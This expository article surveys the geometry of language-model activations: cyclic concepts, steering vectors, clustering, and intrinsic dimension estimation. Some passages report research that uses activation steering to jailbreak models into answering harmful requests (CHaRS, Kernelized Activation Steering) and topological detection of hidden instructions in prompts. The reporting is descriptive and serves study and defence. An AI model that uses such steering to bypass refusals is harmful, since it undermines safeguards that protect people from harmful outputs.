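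Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps either. Their activations moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of around the ring. Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly a later layer responds to small changes at layer 2. The response was weakest at the seven days and stronger in between, which suggests seven separate states. Part of this pattern came from the seven discrete output words, but a weaker form remained after they excluded those words. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had reported smooth changes in the output along a curve fitted through the days. Gupta and colleagues found such changes only when they intervened close to the output.

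Persistent homology on the averages for the seven days cannot distinguish a continuous ring from seven separate clusters, since both give the same seven points. The H0 bars can distinguish them when computed from many activations per day. A densely sampled ring has only short finite H0 bars, while seven tight clusters give six finite bars about as long as the gaps between neighbouring days. Both point clouds would also have a long H1 bar, so a long H1 bar does not imply that the activations form a continuous loop.

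### Discs and tori in modular addition

Small networks trained on one arithmetic task allow a stronger result, because a formula describes their neurons well. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute (a + b) mod 59, the remainder after dividing a + b by 59. Each network looks up a vector for each input, then adds the two vectors, concatenates them, or combines them with an attention layer, depending on its architecture.

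In the simple-neuron model, each first-layer neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b:

N(a, b) = cos(θa + φL) + cos(θb + φR), where θa = 2πfa/59 and θb = 2πfb/59

The frequency f is the same for a whole group of neurons, while the phases φL and φR differ from neuron to neuron. Expanding the cosines gives

N(a, b) = cos θa·cos φL − sin θa·sin φL + cos θb·cos φR − sin θb·sin φR

However many neurons the group contains, its activations depend only on the four numbers cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb. These specify one point on a circle for a and another for b, and all such pairs of points form a torus. If every neuron has equal phases (φL = φR = φ), the terms combine:

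N(a, b) = (cos θa + cos θb)·cos φ − (sin θa + sin θb)·sin φ

The only two numbers that matter now are the coordinates of the sum of two points on a circle. These sums fill a disc with twice the circle's radius.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that equal phases give the disc and independent phases give the torus, except in cases of probability zero. The result requires that the group have enough neurons with varied phases and that the formula hold exactly. Phases related in other ways need separate treatment. For example, a constant offset between φL and φR also gives a disc. If the phases differ by a small angle δ, the two extra dimensions have a weight proportional to sin(δ/2), which makes the torus so flat that persistent homology may show a disc.

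In example networks that add the vectors or use attention, two principal components explained over 99% of a group's variance, as a disc requires. In one that concatenates them, four components explained about 25% each, as a torus requires. The Betti numbers agreed. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 100 copies of each model with one, two and three layers and computed barcodes for the 3,481 possible input pairs:

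| Architecture | First layer, mostly | Later layers and output |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the two vectors | disc (1, 0, 0) | disc or circle |
| Attention, uniform or learned | disc (1, 0, 0) | disc or circle |
| Concatenates the two vectors | torus (1, 2, 1) | circle (1, 1, 0) |

A circle is the natural shape for the output because the 59 answers have a cyclic order. Persistent homology classified some output clouds as discs, but every one that the researchers checked by hand had a small hole that the method had missed.

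These measurements also helped settle a dispute. Networks with learned attention and those with uniform attention had nearly identical shapes, although earlier work had claimed that they use different algorithms. This is the clearest success for Betti numbers among the studies here, since a theory predicted them in advance. However, the researchers had to sort the neurons by frequency before computing any barcodes, and for most concepts in a language model there is no comparable formula for choosing which neurons or directions to isolate.

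### Dates, durations and places

Without such a formula, one can still compare several candidate shapes. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) defines each shape by the distances it implies between labels. A circle, for instance, puts 31 December next to 1 January. The method finds the linear projection of the activations, usually to three dimensions, that best reproduces those distances, and measures the mismatch on held-out examples. It only ranks the shapes it is given, so it cannot discover others.

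The prompts describe three people's activities and ask, for example, who took the bus first. In all five instruction-tuned models tested, from 2 to 70 billion parameters, dates fitted a circle best. Durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, and dates of historical events fitted a semicircle. In three models, the locations of cities fitted a sphere best. These results concern geometry more than topology, because a line and a semicircle have the same Betti numbers. Competing shapes also often had close scores.

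The best-fitting shape changed with the question. When the prompt asked who was born in a particular season, the activations at the prompt's last token fitted separate clusters instead of a circle. A concept can therefore have different shapes in the same model, depending on the token and the task.

Adding noise to the two-dimensional subspace for dates reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B, while the same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. Among the models that performed above chance, how well the circle fit had a rank correlation of 0.51 with accuracy. However, Qwen2.5-3B had the best-fitting circle of the five models and chose the right person only 36% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Llama-3.2-3B scored 81%, although its circle fit less well.

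### Clouds that mix many concepts

Most studies that use persistent homology on language models analyse activations from varied prompts or from all the words of a sentence. The resulting point cloud mixes topic, wording, sentiment and other properties. Its loops and components therefore do not describe the region of any one concept, and cannot be used to predict whether a probe or steering vector for that concept will fail. These studies do show how persistent homology behaves on real activations.

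This group includes work by Fay and colleagues, Malhotra and colleagues, and Gardinazzi and colleagues. It also includes *Hidden Holes* (Fitz, Romero and Schneider, 2024), which compares transformers with older kinds of language model.

| Study | Models | What one point represents | Size of each cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay and colleagues | Six, 3.8B to 70B parameters | Last token of a prompt | 4,096 prompts |
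| Gardinazzi and colleagues | Four, about 7B to 8B | Last token of a prompt | 500 prompts |
| Fitz and colleagues | Recurrent, convolutional and small transformer models | One token | One sentence |
| Malhotra and colleagues | Four, 1B to 7B | Last token of a prompt | 250 prompts, subsampled |

Fay and colleagues compared normal inputs with inputs that contained hidden instructions. With hidden instructions, components merged at larger scales and fewer loops formed, but those loops lasted longer. They call this "topological compression", although the activations were more spread out. However, in Llama 3 70B the number of loops did not change in a consistent direction, and one of the three trends reversed at the last layer in both Phi-3-mini and Mixtral.

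A classifier using barcode statistics distinguished the two conditions perfectly on held-out data at all five layers tested in Mistral 7B. Linear classifiers on the raw activations scored between 0.87 and 1.00. This comparison favours the barcodes, because each barcode summarised 4,096 activations from the same condition, while the linear classifiers had to classify each activation separately. Even so, linear discriminant analysis reached 0.995 at the first layer and 1.000 at the other four. The most influential barcode statistic was the mean death scale of the H0 bars, which largely measures how spread out the activations are. The average distance between points might therefore have worked equally well.

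The number of loops depends heavily on how researchers build the cloud. Fitz and colleagues summarise it with a quantity called perforation:

perforation = β1·log 2 + β2·log 3 + β3·log 5 + …

Perforation adds up the Betti numbers, weighting each by the logarithm of a successive prime so that no two lists of Betti numbers give the same total. In a recurrent network trained on English, German or Japanese, average perforation rose from near zero to the mid-teens, equivalent to about 20 loops per sentence. It stayed low when the training text consisted of random words. In a transformer with 70 million parameters, average perforation fell early in training and then stayed below 2, which allows at most two holes. Fitz and colleagues suggest that holes don't form in transformers because their layers are fully connected. They support this with a convolutional network whose middle layers had intermediate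 perforation, but these architectures differ in many other ways.

By contrast, Gardinazzi and colleagues counted tens of thousands of loops per layer in larger transformers. They used thousands of prompts and linked each point to its four nearest neighbours. With N points, that rule creates at least 2N edges and therefore more than N independent cycles, before triangles fill some of them. The two results do not conflict because they are counts of different things, and both counts depend on more than the model.

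Gardinazzi and colleagues focused on how long loops last. Their method, zigzag persistence, keeps the rule for linking points fixed and moves through the layers instead of increasing a distance threshold. Between each pair of neighbouring layers, it inserts a complex containing only the simplices that both layers share, so that a loop can be followed from one layer to the next. Early layers produced many short-lived loops, and middle layers produced the longest-lived ones. Few new loops then formed until the last two or three layers, where many appeared at once.

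They used these results to choose which layers to delete from a model, and compared their choice with one based on how similar the activations are before and after each block of layers. Across 11 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy with the topological choice was higher in five, equal in three and lower in three. This is one of the few direct comparisons with a simpler method, and the advantage was small.

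Malhotra and colleagues followed four models during fine-tuning and measured how much the H1 barcode changed between successive checkpoints. The change peaked early, at around step 20 in Gemma-3-1B, and then slowed. For 11 of 12 combinations of model and training objective, a larger share of the change fell in the first third of training than when the checkpoints were randomly reordered. The point cloud's average position, its variance and the mean distance between points also changed rapidly at the start but then settled, while the barcodes kept changing. This could mean that loops were still reorganising, or it could be the sum of tiny shifts in many short bars that represent noise.

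Changes in the barcodes did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. The three base models refused only about 2 to 3% of harmful prompts throughout, even though their barcodes changed. In Phi-3-mini, which had already been instruction-tuned, refusals rose to between 8 and 40%.

### How a closed loop cancels a steering vector

The steering vector for "one day later" is zero because the displacements cancel around the week. If c₀ to c₆ are the average activations for Monday to Sunday, then

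(c₁ − c₀) + (c₂ − c₁) + … + (c₆ − c₅) + (c₀ − c₆) = 0

On a ring of radius 1, the mean is zero even though every displacement has length 0.868.

The displacements would also cancel if the seven points were scattered at random, because cancellation requires only that the operation use each day as a destination exactly once. A hole in the activation cloud is therefore not necessary for this failure, nor is it sufficient, since the region for "mentions a weekday" could be a perfect ring and still lie in a consistent direction from text that mentions no weekday. A loop in the barcode may suggest that a concept is cyclic, but comparing the length of the mean displacement with the lengths of the individual displacements detects the cancellation directly.

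Incomplete data can hide the problem by producing a nonzero mean displacement that still does not represent "next day". If a dataset leaves out the step from Sunday to Monday, the mean of the other six displacements is (c₆ − c₀)/6, which points from Monday back to Sunday. On an evenly spaced ring, adding a small amount of this vector moves Wednesday, Thursday and Friday forwards and the other four days backwards.

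The operation that works for every day is a rotation. If μ is the centre of the ring and R rotates its plane by one seventh of a turn, the new position in that plane is

x′ = μ + R(x − μ)

The displacement x′ − x depends on x, so no fixed vector can replace it. Engels and colleagues placed Mistral's layer-5 activation at many positions in the weekday plane and found that the day the model used in its calculation depended mainly on the angle, which gives some support for using angles.

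Rotation also has practical problems. The scatter measured by Gupta and colleagues suggests that context typically shifts the ring's centre by about 0.6 radii. Rotating around the average centre would then misplace the result by about half a radius, when the intended step is only 0.87 radii. The rotation also has to happen where the model uses that circle. At the last token in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, adding one day means turning the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 by 180, 72 and 36 degrees. Feucht and colleagues changed answers by setting such angles, but they had to enlarge the circles tenfold.

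The cancellation does not apply to steering towards one fixed day. On an evenly spaced ring, the average of Monday's activations minus the average of the other six days is

v = (7/6)·(c₀ − μ)

This vector points from the centre towards Monday. Adding enough of it to any other day brings the activation closer in angle to Monday than to any other day. If the model reads the day from the angle, the strength required depends on the starting day:

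| Starting day | Nearest day after adding v once | Strength needed to reach Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday or Sunday | Monday | 0.86 |
| Wednesday or Saturday | Tuesday or Sunday | 1.93 |
| Thursday or Friday | Tuesday or Sunday | 1.54 |

A maximum strength of 1.5, as in the steerability tests by Tan and colleagues, would reach Monday from only two of the other six days. A strength of 2 would work from all six but would push some activations far outside the ring. This overshoot may do little harm, since the regions of low sensitivity that Gupta and colleagues found also extend outwards from each day. When the starting day is known, their method avoids the overshoot by adding the target day's average minus the starting day's average. It can also produce "next day", but needs a different vector for each starting day.

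## Concept regions that fall into separate pieces

The seven weekday clusters are an example of a concept region in several pieces. Several 2026 papers attribute the failures of difference-of-means steering to such pieces and replace the single vector with a set of vectors. This explanation holds only if the pieces are real and the displacements differ between them.

### Detecting pieces

Persistent homology shows a gap between pieces as an unusually long finite H0 bar. Single-linkage clustering finds the components at a chosen scale by deleting every edge of the minimum spanning tree longer than that scale.

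Steering research mostly uses k-means instead. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Density clustering doesn't require the researcher to choose k. A point counts as dense if enough other points lie within a chosen radius, and the algorithm joins neighbouring dense points into clusters and leaves isolated points unassigned.

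The methods disagree when a thin bridge joins two pieces. Suppose 100 points form a square grid with a spacing of 0.2, and an identical square lies across a gap of width 4. All three methods find two pieces. If a single row of 19 more points, also 0.2 apart, crosses the gap, the longest H0 bar shrinks from 4 to 0.2 and the two pieces become one. Density clustering still finds two pieces if a dense point needs at least six points within a radius of 0.3, counting itself, because most points in the row have only three.

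| Cloud | H0 at scale 0.3 | Density clustering | k-means with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares with a gap | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two squares joined by one row | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One unbroken rectangle | 1 | 1 | 2 |

H0 gives the right topological answer for the joined squares, but the density answer is probably more useful for steering, since 19 of the 219 points barely affect a mean.

The last row of the table shows the main weakness of k-means. It always returns k clusters, so k is not a count of components. Researchers often check the clusters with a separation score such as the silhouette. For each point, let a be the average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

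(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the silhouette is the average over all points, which lies between −1 and 1. But a good silhouette does not require a gap. Points spread evenly along an unbroken line, cut in half, score 0.63. A better test is whether the real clusters score higher than clusters found in samples from Topaz's covariance-matched Gaussian.

H0 can also miss pieces that k-means finds. For example, two round Gaussian clumps in 4,096 dimensions might have a standard deviation of 0.25 in each coordinate and centres 6 apart, which is 24 standard deviations. The typical distance between two points is 22.6 within a clump and 23.4 between clumps, and each distance varies by about 0.25. With 125 points per clump, more than 15,000 pairs have one point in each clump, and the closest of these are about as close as ordinary neighbours within a clump, so no long bar appears. Density clustering also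 has difficulty separating the clumps, because no radius separates near points from far ones. k-means can usually recover them because it compares points with centres, where most of the noise averages out.

### When the average displacement fails

Suppose a concept changes activations by (4, 1) in one piece of a region and by (−4, 1) in another. The mean displacement is (0, 1). Each displacement has length √17 ≈ 4.12, so the mean is about a quarter as long, and its cosine with each is 1/4.12 ≈ 0.24. Increasing the steering strength doesn't help, because every multiple of (0, 1) still differs from each displacement by 4 horizontally.

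More generally, if n displacements have equal length and the average cosine between pairs is c, the length of their mean, as a fraction of the length of each, is

√((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

The mean of five displacements at right angles to one another (c = 0) is 45% of their length. The same formula gives the average cosine between the mean and the individual displacements.

Separate pieces in the activation cloud cause this problem only if the displacements differ between them. For example, if one piece is at (−10, 0), another is at (10, 0), and the displacement is (0, 2) in both, the activation cloud has a long H0 bar, but the single vector (0, 2) moves every point to its target. The displacement cloud is therefore the better one to examine.

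Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total squared movement, gives a general version of this condition. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, note that the difference of means is the optimal transport map between two Gaussians with equal covariance. If the covariances differ, the map must also stretch the cloud:

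T(x) = m₂ + A(x − m₁)

where m₁ and m₂ are the means and A is a matrix that turns one covariance into the other. When the covariances are equal, A is the identity and only the shift m₂ − m₁ remains. A plain shift is also optimal for any cloud, Gaussian or not, whose target is a shifted copy of itself. That covers the two distant pieces above. One vector therefore suits a cloud with any number of pieces, provided that the concept moves them all alike.

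Conversely, a source cloud in one piece can need several vectors. Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Kernelized Activation Steering* with a source cloud that lies between two target pieces. The difference of means pushes every activation into the gap between the targets, at any strength. As with the weekdays, the vector is zero if the source and target clouds have the same mean.

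### Pieces created by the answer format

A displacement cloud can also split for reasons that have nothing to do with the concept. Nguyen and colleagues examined contrastive datasets for persona traits in which each prompt has two possible answers, Yes and No. For half of the prompts, Yes is the answer that expresses the trait, and for the other half it is No. Each displacement therefore has two parts:

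displacement = b + t if Yes matches the trait, and b − t if No does

Here b is the effect of the trait, which varies from prompt to prompt, and t is the change in activation when the token "No" is replaced by "Yes". Nguyen and colleagues call the direction of t the answer-polarity axis. They cut the longest edge of the spanning tree, which split the displacements into two lobes of 350, with the same prompts in each lobe at all 32 layers. The axis hardly distinguishes activations with the trait from those without it, because each group contains equal numbers of Yes and No answers.

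This changes how to read the displacements (4, 1) and (−4, 1). If the horizontal coordinate is the answer token and the vertical one is the trait, the mean (0, 1) is exactly the vector we want. The low cosine of 0.24 and the two pieces are then artefacts of how the questions were written, and averaging removes them. If the horizontal coordinate is part of the concept, the same numbers reflect a real failure. We can tell these cases apart by labelling each point with its answer token, but not from the shape of the displacement cloud alone.

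Averaging removes the artefact only in balanced data. With 400 Yes-matching prompts and 300 No-matching ones, a seventh of t remains, and the mean becomes (0.57, 1). Steering with this vector would also push the model towards saying Yes, whatever the question. Datasets that use the letters A and B can split in the same way. A researcher can project the displacements onto the space orthogonal to t and check whether they still form separate pieces. Nguyen and colleagues used this projection only as a diagnostic, not for steering.

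### Gains from using several vectors

Three recent methods cluster the activations and then choose or blend vectors for each input.

- CHaRS, the method of Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, runs k-means separately on the activations with and without the concept. It uses optimal transport to match the clusters, takes the vector between each matched pair of centres, and blends these vectors according to how close the input is to each source centre. With one cluster on each side, it reduces exactly to the difference of means.
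- Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, steer individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. For each selected head, they form two to six clusters on each side and pair them so that the resulting directions agree with one another as closely as possible. Each input then gets one direction. A "nearest-cluster" rule picks the direction of the closest centre, and a "min-perp" rule picks the direction with the smallest component at right angles to the input's activation.
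- Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MAST*, work with models that take images as well as text. They collect 128 examples for each of four visual tasks: judging spatial relations, counting, comparing distances and comparing depths. Within each task they form five clusters and represent each by its medoid, the example most central to the cluster. A new question gets a blend of vectors from the three medoids whose prompts have the most similar activations.

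The next table compares them with a single difference-of-means vector. The averages for CHaRS and IDEEA weight every model equally, and the IDEEA row uses the min-perp rule.

| Method and measure | No steering | One vector | Several vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS: harmful requests answered, seven models | – | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| IDEEA: truthful and informative answers, six models | 60.1% | 66.4% | 75.2% |
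| MAST: visual questions, LLaVA-v1.5 | 50.9% | 49.7% | 68.0% |
| MAST: visual questions, Qwen2-VL | 77.4% | 77.4% | 80.8% |

The CHaRS figures come from a jailbreaking test, which measures how often steering makes a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The test set has only 104 requests, so the gains of 1.0 to 6.7 points amount to between one and seven extra requests per model. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues also tuned the number of clusters for each model, and their main results are the best scores from those sweeps. Near a 91% success rate, sampling error is about 2.8 points, so picking the best of up to 15 settings could produce part of the gain, though less than if each setting had been tested on different requests.

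CHaRS also reduced toxic text in a test on 1,000 prompts. In Llama3-8B, the share of toxic outputs was 4.8% without steering, 1.9% with an existing method, Linear-AcT, and 1.2% with CHaRS. Linear-AcT learns a scaling as well as a shift at each layer, so the drop from 1.9% to 1.2% does not measure the gain over a single global vector.

IDEEA guards better against lucky tuning, because Wang and colleagues chose settings on four fifths of the evaluation questions and scored them on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot score well by refusing to answer. They report average improvements over the unsteered model of 34.2% for min-perp and 28.5% for nearest-cluster, compared with 16.2% for one vector per head. About half of the 34.2% comes from the smallest model, Gemma2 2B, whose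 score rose from 0.279 to 0.572. In Mistral 7B and Gemma2 9B, the single vector scored slightly higher than min-perp.

Unsteered Llama2 7B refused 37% of the questions. Steering with a single vector reduced this only to 31%, while min-perp reduced it to 8%. Wang and colleagues speculate that truthful answers may include confident statements, careful hedges and refusals, and that a single direction tends to lead to the refusals. If so, the target region has several separate pieces, as in the case that *Kernelized Activation Steering* describes.

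MAST has the largest gain, but its baseline is also the easiest to beat. That baseline is a single vector averaged over four different tasks, so one mean vector per task would be a fairer comparison. How finely to divide a concept is a separate problem from the shape of its region. On Qwen2-VL, which already answered most questions correctly, MAST gained 3.4 points, and its gain on counting was not statistically significant.

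### Extra parameters as an alternative explanation

A method that uses several vectors can outperform one that uses a single vector even if the concept region is in one piece, because several vectors hold more information and make the method more flexible. MAST's default set-up stores 60 times as many numbers as a global vector. The ablations, which remove or alter parts of a method, rule out the simplest version of this explanation, that adding vectors always helps, because extra vectors often made results worse.

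CHaRS gives the clearest example. On Qwen2.5-7B, one vector succeeded on 91.3% of the requests, and five clusters per side gave these results under different ways of matching them:

| Matching of source and target clusters | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 95.2% |
| Nearest target cluster | 76.9% |
| Every source cluster to all targets equally | 42.3% |

The bottom row uses the same number of clusters as the top row. Matching every source cluster equally to all targets moves each one towards the same average target, which erases the differences between inputs. Giving each cluster its own spread along each coordinate lowered the success rate from 95.2% to 86.5%, possibly because there was too little data to estimate the extra parameters.

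IDEEA's ablations also show that the choice of vectors matters and that a larger set is not automatically better. Wang and colleagues let each input combine any positive cluster with any negative one, which expands the pool from n directions to n². This variant scored below the nearest-cluster rule on all six models, by 0.033 on average.

These results still don't show that the useful vectors correspond to separate pieces. If they did correspond, steering should work best when the number of clusters matches the number of pieces, but Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of clusters and success. Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters for each head by silhouette, and this did worse than the n² variant on all six models. The comparison is not clean, because the silhouette variant also allowed different numbers of positive and negative clusters.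 Min-perp raises the same doubt, because it ignores which cluster the input is in, yet on average it beat the nearest-cluster rule on truthfulness.

MAST's accuracy keeps rising as clusters are added, even when the clusters become too small to look like separate pieces of a concept region. On held-out validation questions for LLaVA-v1.5, average accuracy was 67.7% with five clusters per task, 72.5% with 16 and 72.9% with 64. With 64, each cluster contains about two examples, so the method is close to looking up the most similar past questions and reusing their displacements. The improvement was uneven. Accuracy on spatial relations reached 100%, but accuracy on distance comparison fell from 43% to 21%, so Chen and colleagues kept five clusters.

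### Evidence that the pieces are real

Chen and colleagues argue more directly that concept regions are split into separate pieces. In a two-dimensional map of LLaVA-v1.5's layer-16 activations, the global mean falls in the empty space between the clusters, and the vectors of different clusters point in conflicting directions.

In high dimensions, an empty space around the mean is weak evidence that a concept region is in separate pieces. In 4,096 dimensions, the points in a single round Gaussian cloud lie about 64 standard deviations from the mean, so the space around the mean is empty even though the cloud is in one piece. The map comes from UMAP, which tries to keep neighbours together but does not preserve the sizes of gaps.

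The separation scores don't show whether the clusters within each task are separate pieces either. The Davies–Bouldin index divides the combined radii of two clusters by the distance between their centres, takes the worst neighbour for each cluster, and averages the results, so lower is better. MAST's clusters score between 1.8 and 2.1 within each task. The unbroken line cut in half scores better, at 0.5, but high-dimensional noise inflates the radii and could hide real pieces in MAST's data. The evidence that the four tasks occupy different parts of the space is stronger. The nearest of the 20 medoids belonged to the right task for 77% of test questions, compared with 25% for a random choice.

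The conflict between directions matters more because it concerns the displacements. The average cosine between the five medoids' vectors was 0.03 for distance, 0.06 for depth, 0.22 for relations and 0.36 for counting. But each vector is the displacement of a single example, so if examples are noisy, two from the same cluster could also be almost at right angles. Comparing pairs within a cluster with pairs from different clusters would show how much of the conflict comes from the clusters.

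Answer polarity could also contribute. Chen and colleagues build each displacement from a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, and they score the model on option letters. If the answers in the displacements are also letters, the sign of the displacement depends on which letter is correct. Such a sign change could explain why one cluster for spatial relations has negative cosines with all four others, as low as −0.40. Chen and colleagues also tried displacements that contain no answers, contrasting an instruction to use the image with one to ignore it. Steering with these displacements reduced accuracy to 22%, from 47% without steering. The new instructions may have been a poor contrast, but the result shows that MAST's success depends on how it builds the displacements as well as on how it clusters them.

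Clusters can also reflect wording. CHaRS sorted harmful requests into ten groups, which Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues labelled by topic, such as fraud planning or malware. All the examples they list for fraud planning begin with "Outline", and all those for deception begin with "Write". The requests' last-token activations may differ because the requests ask for different kinds of text. If so, the separate pieces would reflect differences between the prompts rather than within the concept of harm, though different requests may still need different vectors.

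*Kernelized Activation Steering* adapts the steering vector to each input without forming clusters. It pulls each activation towards nearby target examples and pushes it away from nearby source examples. This jailbroke Gemma and Qwen models more successfully than a single vector did, and matched the single vector in Llama. The gain therefore doesn't require dividing the region into pieces. A curved region in one piece would produce the same gain, because the best direction changes gradually along it and each extra vector has to cover only a short stretch.

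## Estimating the intrinsic dimension of a concept region

A concept region's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed locally to describe its points. Researchers have to estimate it from a finite sample, and the most common method uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours.

### The TwoNN estimator

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced the TwoNN method in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). It relies on the fact that the volume of a ball of radius r in d dimensions is proportional to r^d.

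Take a point whose second-nearest neighbour is at distance r₂, and assume that the data has constant density within that distance. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The probability that it lies within a smaller distance s is the smaller ball's share of the volume, (s/r₂)^d. If r₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and μ = r₂/r₁, then μ exceeds a value m exactly when r₁ is less than r₂/m, so

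P(μ > m) = m^(−d)

Differentiating gives the probability density of μ:

P(μ) = d·μ^(−d−1)

The ratio r₂/r₁ doesn't depend on the density of the data, because packing the points more tightly shrinks both distances by the same factor. Its median is 2^(1/d), which falls from 2 on a line to 1.41 on a surface, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.007 in a hundred. The ratio approaches 1 because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface, so both neighbours are at almost the same distance.

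For N points with independent ratios, the log-likelihood is

N·log d − (d + 1)·Σ log μ

Its derivative with respect to d is N/d − Σ log μ, which is zero at the maximum-likelihood estimate:

d̂ = N / Σ log μ

Suppose five points have the ratios 1.2, 1.5, 2.0, 1.1 and 1.4. Their natural logarithms add up to 1.713, so the estimate is 5/1.713 ≈ 2.9. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) derive an exact confidence interval in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*. At the 95% level, it runs from 0.9 to 6.0 here, so five points are far too few for a reliable estimate. They also replace N with N − 1 to remove a bias, which lowers the estimate to 2.3. With 250 points, the interval narrows to about 12% on either side of the estimate. The interval covers only chance variation in the ratios, and it treats them as independent even though nearby points often share neighbours.

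Facco and colleagues fit a line instead of maximising the likelihood. If F(μ) is the share of ratios no larger than μ, the formula above implies that −log(1 − F) = d·log μ. They plot −log(1 − F) against log μ and estimate d as the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin. They leave out the largest tenth of the ratios because a few extreme values can tilt the line.

### Estimators that use more neighbours

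The older Levina–Bickel estimator uses k neighbours instead of two. At each point it computes

d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ log(r_k / r_j) ]⁻¹

where the sum runs over the k − 1 nearest neighbours. With k = 2, this is 1/log μ. Levina and Bickel then averaged the values from all points, while MacKay and Ghahramani later showed that the likelihood calls for averaging their inverses and inverting the result. The difference can be large. For the five ratios above, the plain average is 4.6, while the corrected version gives 2.9, the same as TwoNN. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) describes both versions alongside TwoNN, so a reader comparing "MLE" estimates between papers needs to check which average they use.

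Using more neighbours reduces the random error but requires density to be constant and curvature to be small over a larger area. Denti and colleagues' Gride estimator compromises by using the ratio of a point's distances to its 2k-th and k-th nearest neighbours. Repeating the estimate with larger values of k shows how it changes with neighbourhood size.

### Linear measures and the gap between them

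Principal component analysis gives the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of a cloud along perpendicular directions. One linear measure of dimension is the number of components needed to reach a fixed share of the total variance, often 99%. Another is the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The participation ratio equals m if m directions have equal variance and the others have none. It is sensitive to dominant directions. If one direction has 30% of the variance, the ratio cannot exceed about 11.

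A curved line can have a very high linear dimension. Consider the closed curve

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t)

A single number, t, specifies each point on the curve, so the intrinsic dimension is one. But when t is evenly distributed, the 100 coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the participation ratio is 100 and it takes 99 components to reach 99% of the variance. TwoNN gives about 1 if the sample is dense enough that each point's nearest neighbours are next to it along the curve. In a sparse sample, the nearest neighbours lie on unrelated stretches of the curve, where nearly all distances are about 10. The ratios of second-neighbour to first-neighbour distance are then close to 1, which makes the estimate far too high.

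*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) reports a gap of this kind in language models. The test sentences were 17 words long and were generated by choosing words from 12 categories of 50 words each. At the last token, TwoNN gave dimensions on the order of 10, while the number of components needed for 99% of the variance was on the order of 1,000. Across Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the number of components grew in proportion to the width of the activations, but the TwoNN estimate hardly changed. By the end of training, the TwoNN estimate reflected how many meaningful word choices the sentences allowed. The number of components reflected the superficial variety of the word sequences, which remains even if the words are shuffled.

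A flat cloud can also produce a gap, so the gap alone does not show that the activations lie on a strongly curved, ten-dimensional surface. Suppose a Gaussian cloud has variance 1 in ten directions and 0.002 in another 1,000. Reaching 99% of its variance takes 950 components, while its participation ratio is only 14. The two linear measures differ by a factor of 66 without any curvature, because the 99% threshold counts many directions that each have very little variance. A better test for curvature would be to run TwoNN on the real activations and on samples from Topaz's covariance-matched Gaussian. If the estimate for the real activations is clearly lower, the variances alone do not explain the gap.

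Researchers can also use PCA to measure dimension locally by applying it to one small neighbourhood at a time and counting the large variances. A common rule is to count every variance above 5% of the largest. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, found that local PCA with this rule often outperformed most alternatives. However, a point and its 20 nearest neighbours span at most 20 directions, so the estimate cannot exceed 20 even if the true dimension is higher.

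### Errors from sampling, noise and duplicates

Tests on artificial clouds show how far TwoNN can miss:

| Cloud | Points | True dimension | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet rolled up in three dimensions | 2,500 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Cube with opposite faces joined | 2,500 | 14 | 13.9 |
| Heavy-tailed cloud, all ratios | 2,500 | 20 | 6.1 |
| Heavy-tailed cloud, largest tenth left out | 2,500 | 20 | 22.2 |
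| Ordinary cube | 32,000 | 50 | 34 |
| Spiral with noise in three dimensions | 5,000 | 1 | 3.0 |

The first four rows come from Facco and colleagues and the last from Denti and colleagues. The result for the ordinary cube comes from Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*.

The cube's estimate is too low because in 50 dimensions most points lie close to a face, with no neighbours beyond it, so the density is not constant even at short range. More generally, the number of points needed to fill a region evenly grows exponentially with its dimension, and Denti and colleagues recommend treating high estimates as lower bounds. The shortfall is severe for clouds as small as those in steering studies. TwoNN would give roughly 300 for 250 points drawn from round Gaussian noise in 4,096 dimensions. An estimate of 30 from 250 activations could therefore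 be well below the true value, and comparing two concepts requires clouds of the same size.

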